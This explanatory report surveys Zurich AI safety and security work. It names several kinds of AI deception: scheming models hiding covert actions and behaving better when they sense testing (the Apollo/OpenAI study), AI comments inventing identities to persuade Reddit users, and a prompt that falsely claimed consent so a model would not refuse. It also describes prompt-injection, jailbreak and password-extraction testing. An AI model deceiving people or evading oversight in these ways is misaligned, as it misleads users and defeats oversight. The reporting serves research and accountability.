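More recently, ETH researchers have studied what people can do with a language model that follows its instructions. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify people who write under pseudonyms. The team includes Tramèr and other ETH researchers, as well as colleagues at Anthropic and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. To match writers across two collections of pseudonymous texts, their system extracts clues about each writer, searches for people with similar clues and then reasons about the best candidates to rule out false matches. With internet access, their agent identified users of the forum Hacker News with high precision, doing work that would take a human investigator hours.

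Older methods of this kind needed structured data, such as lists of film ratings, while this one works on ordinary posts. Many people who write under a pseudonym have relied on nobody spending hours to find them. CaMeL does not protect them, because here the user is the attacker and the model does what the user wants.

ETH academics also helped to build a test of whether models can break cryptography, according to Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) contains 191 tasks, mostly from competitions run by NIST, the American standards agency. Some of the encryption schemes have known weaknesses and others have none that anyone has found. A computer can check a practical attack automatically, so the results are hard to dispute. The models found new attacks as well as known ones. Their findings included a way to recover the secret key of a scheme called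 SpoC and an error in the published security proof of another, KINDI.

### Lakera: collecting attacks through a game

Lakera, a Zurich start-up founded in 2021, sells a more conventional defence than CaMeL. Its main product, Lakera Guard, inspects the text going into and out of a language model and flags likely attacks. A company can add such a filter to an existing system without redesigning it. But filters have to recognise each attack to stop it, and they can also flag harmless text. In the AgentDojo tests, a detector from another company, ProtectAI, raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks.

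A detector needs a steady supply of new attacks to learn from, and Lakera gets many of them from Gandalf, an online game it released in 2023. The player chats with a language model that knows a password and tries to make it reveal the password. Each level adds another defence. Players see what fails and try something else, so their attempts resemble an adaptive attacker's more closely than a fixed list would. But they type their attacks straight into the chat, whereas the attacker in the email example has to plant one message without knowing whether it will work. Data from the game is probably more useful for detecting the first kind of attack than the second.

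In September 2025 the Israeli security company Check Point announced that it was buying the start-up Lakera and would build its AI security centre around it. The research was to stay in Zurich.

### COMPL-AI: from the EU AI Act to a score

The EU AI Act requires some AI systems to be secure but does not explain how to measure security. In October 2024, ETH, the Zurich start-up LatticeFlow AI and INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, published COMPL-AI, a set of tests meant to fill this gap for language models. Martin Vechev founded INSAIT and leads the Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems (SRI) Lab at ETH. The partners derived 12 technical requirements from six ethical principles in the Act and linked those requirements to 27 benchmarks, according to Sciena's *How law-abiding is AI?*

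One of the six principles in *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) is technical robustness and safety. Under it, Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those in education or critical infrastructure, to withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". The researchers translate this into a requirement they call cyberattack resilience. Because they test a model without the software around it, they narrow the requirement to prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's rules.

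COMPL-AI runs two existing collections of hand-written attacks. Those in Tensor Trust are meant to make the model abandon or disclose its instructions. LLM RuLES has 14 scenarios in which the model must follow a simple rule while a user tries to talk it into breaking it. These tests produce a score from 0 to 1, which COMPL-AI averages with a score for robustness and predictability. That second score is based partly on whether spelling mistakes or dialect in a question change the model's answer. The combined score was 0.83 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.81 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.40 for the small Mistral-7B.

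Overall scores for the first 12 models ranged from 0.72 to 0.84, which understates the differences between them. Every model scored at least 0.99 for privacy and data governance, in part because the privacy test could not detect memorised personal data in any of them, and at least 0.96 for social and environmental well-being. Without these two principles, GPT-4 Turbo's score drops from 0.84 to 0.74 and Mistral-7B's from 0.72 to 0.55. The Star's *Exclusive-EU AI Act checker reveals Big Tech's compliance pitfalls* (2024) reported averages of 0.75 or above for models from five companies. But in its own announcement, INSAIT (2024) pointed out that many models scored only about 50 per cent on the cybersecurity and fairness tests.

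The partners have since tested more models. INSAIT reported that two small DeepSeek models ranked last on cybersecurity among all the models tested. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had made them by distilling its large model into Llama and Qwen models. They were easier to hijack and more biased than the original Llama and Qwen models, but produced less toxic text. This is one of the more useful results from COMPL-AI, because a company that had checked only the original model would have missed these changes.

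### Is a good score legal compliance?

Guldimann and colleagues describe COMPL-AI as unofficial and warn against giving its results any legal meaning. A spokesman for the European Commission welcomed it as a "first step". LatticeFlow AI, which has a commercial reason to make stronger claims, calls COMPL-AI "aligned with the EU AI Act" in *LatticeFlow Launches AI Insights*, a press release for a paid service that builds on the project.

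Neither COMPL-AI nor the Act sets a pass mark. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of security, which authorities and courts will have to interpret. The Act also regulates whole systems and the conduct of the companies behind them, including how they manage risks, while COMPL-AI mostly tests a model alone. An email assistant might be secure despite its model's poor score because its engineers built something like CaMeL around the model, or it might leak data through a carelessly built connection to the company's files even though its model scored very well.

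A low score is nevertheless more informative than a high one. A model that fails against well-known, hand-written attacks is plainly not resilient, and its developer knows what to fix. A model that withstands them may still fail against adaptive attackers, who often break defences that have passed fixed tests of this kind.

Companies also have longer to prepare than the researchers expected in 2024. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act* gives the new starting date as 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. An ordinary email assistant probably does not count as high-risk, so Article 15 would not protect its users even after that date.

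Benchmarks of this kind are of little use for alignment. *Bench-2-CoP*, a study summarised by HumanXAI (2026), compared 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks with the abilities and tendencies that worry EU regulators. Over 90 per cent of the relevant questions concerned made-up facts or unreliable performance, and none concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI autonomously.

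### From a reading group to Zurich AI Safety

Zurich AI Safety (ZAIS) is mainly interested in those neglected subjects. The group began as the Zurich AI Alignment (ZAIA) reading group and has organised talks, courses and social events since 2022. It remains close to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. EA Switzerland, the movement's national organisation, gives ZAIS members individual career advice and worked with the group to find money for a director. The two also share a co-working space in Zurich with Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception.

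Zurich AI Safety (ZAIS) teaches and connects people more than it does research. Newcomers can take its AI Safety Fundamentals course or attend its AI Futures talks, which have drawn up to 40 new people at a time. Its reading group is more advanced, and the invitation to one meeting, *Paper Reading Group*, recommends experience in machine learning and some background in AI safety. Twenty-three people attended that meeting, where Alex Lloyd presented a paper on "scheming" that he had written with colleagues from Apollo Research.

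A scheming model pursues its own aims and hides this from the people in charge, as the email assistant would if it deleted complaints and lied about it. In Apollo's 2025 study with OpenAI, researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against deception before acting. In tests, its rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also noticed more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer, so part of the improvement might disappear in real use. Unlike a security tester, who can check whether the money has left the account, an alignment tester also has to ask whether the model would have behaved the same way unobserved.

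Until 2026 volunteers did all of ZAIS's work. In autumn 2025 the group sought candidates for a director's post it could not yet fund, and by March 2026 it had secured money for 14 months of full-time work starting that May. The director was to advise students and experienced engineers on careers in AI safety, recruit at companies such as Google, IBM and Microsoft, manage seven volunteers and raise further funding. The salary was 75,000 francs, about a quarter of the minimum in Anthropic's advertised range in Zurich, though some of the safety jobs that ZAIS steers engineers towards are at better-funded organisations.

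### The safety conferences

The group's largest event so far with published results was the Zurich AI Safety Day, held at ETH on 27 September 2025. The group organised it with BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs AI safety courses, and Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, paid for it. Over 350 people applied. More than 200 took part, and so did over 20 organisations, including Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. About 36.5 per cent of participants were new to the field, close to the organisers' target of 40 per cent.

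The 85 participants who answered the survey rated the day 4.63 out of 5, and 80 per cent of them (68 people) said they had decided on concrete next steps. They were only about a third of those present, and people who enjoyed a conference are more likely to fill in its questionnaire. If even half of the 68 followed through, that would be a good result for one day, but nobody has published figures on how many did.

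The organisers also invited journalists and politicians, but none came. Such outreach was not one of their main aims, and their funding was confirmed only a month before the event. The day connected researchers with one another and with possible employers, but it did not bring their concerns to the people who make Swiss AI policy. ZAIS has a reason to try again, since Geneva will host a global AI summit in 2027.

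The organisers planned a larger successor, the Swiss AI Safety Days, for 7 and 8 November 2026 at ETH. Santos, mariuswenk and patrickwidmann (2026) announced it in July in *Save the date*, with a target of more than 300 participants and 30 organisations. They promised more time for networking, which participants had valued most the year before, and sessions on governance as well as technical research. They also advertised the first conference as "Best Event in Swiss AI Weeks", a prize from a local performance art group.

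## Consent and accountability: the Reddit persuasion experiment and the rules for public offices

People can be wronged by how an AI system is used on them, even if the system is secure, lawful and well aligned. Informed consent means that people know they are being studied or influenced and agree to it. Accountability means that an identifiable person or institution must explain how they used a system and answer for the results.

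Consent and accountability can each exist without the other. Someone who accepts the terms of a chatbot run by an anonymous developer has consented, but has nobody to complain to if its advice is harmful. A resident whose tax office uses software to select returns for closer inspection never agreed to that and cannot choose another office. But she can ask for reasons and appeal, and an official has to reply.

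In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich, a cantonal university separate from ETH, ran an experiment without the consent of the people they studied. It is less clear whether anyone properly answered for it.

### Secret accounts in a debating forum

r/changemyview is a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes the original poster reconsider, the poster awards it a "delta". The forum bans undisclosed AI-generated comments.

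From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted such comments through accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary members. They told the moderators on 17 March, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, but the archive that the moderators later released contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts.

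The researchers described their method in a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They left out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, language models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, and the models used these guesses to write the reply. In the community-aligned condition, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o they had trained further on past comments that had earned deltas.

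The software wrote 16 candidate replies to each post. A language model compared them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner, usually about 15 minutes after the original post. The researchers say one of them read every comment before it was posted to make sure it was not harmful.

Many comments claimed invented identities or experiences. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* documented one account that wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape and another that wrote "as a Black man" critical of Black Lives Matter. Others posed as a trauma counsellor or an employee of a domestic violence shelter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label the whole archive and found that 43 per cent of the comments claimed an identity or personal experience in the first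 person. They checked a sample of 100 of these labels by hand and found no systematic errors.

The Decoder suggests that the false identities belonged to the personalised condition. The archive does not record which condition each comment came from, but 43 per cent of the comments used a false identity. If the three conditions were about equal in size, each produced about a third of the comments, so the models must also have invented identities in at least one of the other two.

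### What the deltas measure

The researchers reported these results for 478 posts:

| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human members | 2.7% | 2–3% |

Random assignment makes the comparison between the AI conditions fairly trustworthy. Personalised replies received deltas 1.2 percentage points more often than generic ones, a difference of roughly two deltas with about 160 posts in each condition. So the experiment gives no good evidence that profiling people made the comments more persuasive, although the profiling was one of the most intrusive things the researchers did.

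The comparison with human members is much weaker, because members chose which posts to answer instead of being assigned to them at random. Many also write one quick reply and leave, whereas the AI comments were each the best of 16 attempts. Almost all the AI comments appeared early in the discussion, though the researchers say that their results held after they adjusted for timing. They also compared the AI conditions with individual members who had written at least 30 comments in a year, and the personalised replies did better than 99 per cent of them. That addresses the concern about careless commenters, but the models could also make up whatever personal history suited the argument, which gave them an advantage over honest members, who were presumably the majority.

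The researchers also dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts they had commented on, or 55 per cent, because the posts later disappeared. AI comments on the remaining 478 earned about 70 deltas, if the conditions were equal in size. If none of the dropped posts had produced a delta, the overall AI rate would be 6.6 per cent rather than about 15. The Decoder's totals give a similar figure, 137 out of 1,783, or 7.7 per cent. Both rates are still more than twice the human rate, so the AI comments were probably more successful than the average member's, though by less than the headline figure of "three to six times".

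A delta is also limited evidence of persuasion, because a poster can award one for a single good point and keep the original opinion. The researchers did not ask posters weeks later what they believed, and they could not be certain that every poster was a person.

### The case for doing it secretly

In their message to the moderators, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but said that the importance of the subject justified it. Their defence assumes that the risk has to be measured where people really argue, that disclosure would have ruined the measurement, and that the harm was small. All three must be true, because even a harmless experiment has no excuse for going without consent if it could have worked with it.

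The researchers had a good argument for the first premise. Most earlier studies used paid participants, and people who know they are being studied may behave differently. The moderators replied that the experiment showed nothing new and that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on members. But a downloaded discussion cannot show whether the person who started it would have given a new reply a delta, so OpenAI's method is not a full substitute.

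Later research supports the researchers on this point, though it makes their fears look less urgent. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 participants in three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because outside a survey nobody has to sit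 through a persuasive conversation.

This does not refute the Reddit results, because the two experiments hid different things from their participants. The chatbot users did not know that anyone was trying to persuade them. The members of r/changemyview had asked for persuasion and knew the replies were attempts at it, but did not know that a machine was writing or that they were in a study. Because the attempt to persuade was open, the Reddit experiment is closer to the single open conversation, which had the large effect.

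The second premise, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, is the weakest. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved participants' attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent label saying it was AI. When participants also read the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its aim, the effect fell to 6.3 points.

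The British findings apply only imperfectly to Reddit. Nearly all of the British participants realised that they were talking to an AI even without a label, whereas a label on r/changemyview would have told users something they didn't know. It would probably also have annoyed them, since the forum bans AI comments. But the disclosure that halved the effect was about the intention to persuade, which r/changemyview users already knew about.

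Researchers can also get consent without telling participants whether they are talking to a person or an AI, as in the experiments for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), where every participant gave informed consent. The Zurich researchers could have asked the moderators to recruit volunteers who agreed that some replies to their posts over the following months might come from AI. Volunteers might have been more suspicious than other members, which would have made the experiment somewhat less realistic. The moderators might also have said no, and they later wrote that they would have refused the actual experiment, but a possible refusal is a poor reason not to ask.

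To support the third premise, the researchers pointed to their review of each comment. They also argued that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI. That claim is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's finding that one account had argued for killing people born with severe disabilities.

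Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, said that deceiving people in an online community without their consent could not count as low-risk. She called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, was more worried about the forum as a whole. It works only if members believe they are arguing with people, and she asked whether they still would.

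Gilbert's objection is harder for the researchers to answer, because checking individual comments cannot prevent this kind of harm. Even a polite comment about teachers' pay damages trust once readers learn that a machine wrote it. Jaidka and Ahmed apply the same reasoning to research ethics, which has traditionally focused on individual consent. They suggest that researchers should also consult the community in such studies.

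### Who answered for it

The researchers wrote in their draft that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. But a university spokesperson told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*) that the committee had considered the project "exceptionally challenging". It had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules completely. The researchers broke the platform's rules and told participants nothing beforehand. The committee's recommendations are not legally binding, so the researchers remained responsible for the project.

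According to the moderators' announcement, which the AI Incident Database preserves as *META* (2025), the committee had authorised arguments based on people's values, but the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. One of their prompts falsely told the profiling model that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", presumably so that the model would not refuse the task.

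After the moderators complained, the committee investigated and the university formally warned the head of the project. It promised stricter reviews and said researchers would have to coordinate with online communities before future experiments. But it declined the moderators' request to oppose publication, saying the findings were important and the risks "minimal", and that it had no power to forbid publication.

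Reddit responded more harshly. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Reddit banned all the accounts. It had removed some earlier for breaking its terms of use, without knowing about the study, and only 13 were still active when the moderators published their list. No member had voiced any suspicion, but Reddit had evidently found something wrong with many of the accounts, which weakens the researchers' claim that AI accounts could blend in unnoticed.

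Within days of the announcement, the researchers decided not to publish. They apologised and said they had permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Jaidka and Ahmed could study the draft and the comments because both are still in circulation.

There was some accountability, most of it after the experiment. The university gave explanations, one person received a warning, and the rules changed. But the university refused to name the researchers or their department, and the researchers answered the press only through an anonymous email address. Members still could not find out who had profiled them.

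### Public offices, where consent does little work

A resident who writes to a public office has little choice about how it handles her letter. Consent protects her poorly, because refusing may mean going without an answer, so most of her protection has to come from the rules for officials.

The basic rules come from the Canton of Zurich's information and data protection act (IDG). It binds the canton's offices, the University of Zurich and the canton's municipalities, including the City of Zurich. These institutions write instructions for their own staff. Binding rules on online AI generators took effect in Illnau-Effretikon, a small town in the canton, in 2025. The town's decision, *Weisung zur Nutzung von Online-KI-Generatoren* (2025), notes that staff increasingly used such tools for drafts, analyses and translations.

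The City of Zurich's data protection office supervises how the administration handles personal data. In its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht der Datenschutzstelle 2025*, it devotes one chapter to AI and data protection and another to Microsoft 365, the office software used across the administration, where it sees a need for changes. The two subjects overlap because Microsoft builds its AI assistant, Copilot, into programs that officials already use.

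The University of Zurich's staff guide, *Leitfaden zur Nutzung von KI-Systemen*, shows what the IDG means for everyday work with AI. Staff may keep personal data, including AI-generated text and the chat history, only as long as they need it for their purpose. AI-generated images and sound always need a label. Anyone who publishes or reuses AI-generated content without substantially revising it must declare it, a standard that would have required a declaration on every one of the Reddit comments.

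The same rules would apply to a city official answering a resident who asks to pay her tax bill in instalments because she is ill. Her letter contains her name, address, debts and information about her health, which the IDG specially protects. Pasting it into a public chatbot would send all of this to an outside company. The official can instead ask the chatbot for a polite reply to "a resident who wants to pay in instalments" and add the personal details afterwards in the office's own system. A model running on the city's own computers would make this easier, as Apertus does for Ticino's migration files.

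The official then has to check the draft, since a language model can easily produce a false deadline or a promise of a deferral that the tax rules do not allow. The university's rule would require a declaration if the official sent the draft almost unchanged, but not if the official rewrote it substantially. Finally, the official deletes the chat once it is no longer needed. The resident may never learn that AI was involved, but the official is responsible for what the letter promises.

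This arrangement works less well when software ranks or decides cases and an official only approves the result, because residents may not know there is anything to ask about. In 2023 the cantonal government proposed a complete revision of the IDG, with a public register of algorithmic decision systems that can affect people's fundamental rights. Residents and journalists could then look up which office uses which system. The register would not require offices to get anyone's consent, and they would probably not have to list a tool that only helps draft letters.

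### Testing with the authority in the room

The Canton of Zurich also runs an Innovation Sandbox for AI, which its economic development office started in 2022. Companies, research institutions and public bodies can propose projects. The canton helps selected projects work out which laws apply, can make public data available to them, and publishes the findings for others to use.

For example, a company that wants to count free parking spaces with cameras might not know whether its pictures count as personal data. In a sandbox, it can go through the question with the authorities before a town installs the cameras. The authorities might accept the pictures if their resolution is too low to show faces or number plates. The company would then adjust the cameras, and the next town could start from the published answer.

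Participants in Zurich's sandbox are as liable as anyone else if they break the law during a project. Some regulators' sandboxes suspend certain rules for a trial, but the office that runs Zurich's is itself bound by cantonal and federal law and cannot exempt anyone from data protection law. Similarly, the University of Zurich's ethics committee could advise the researchers before the Reddit study started, but it could not consent on behalf of the forum's members.
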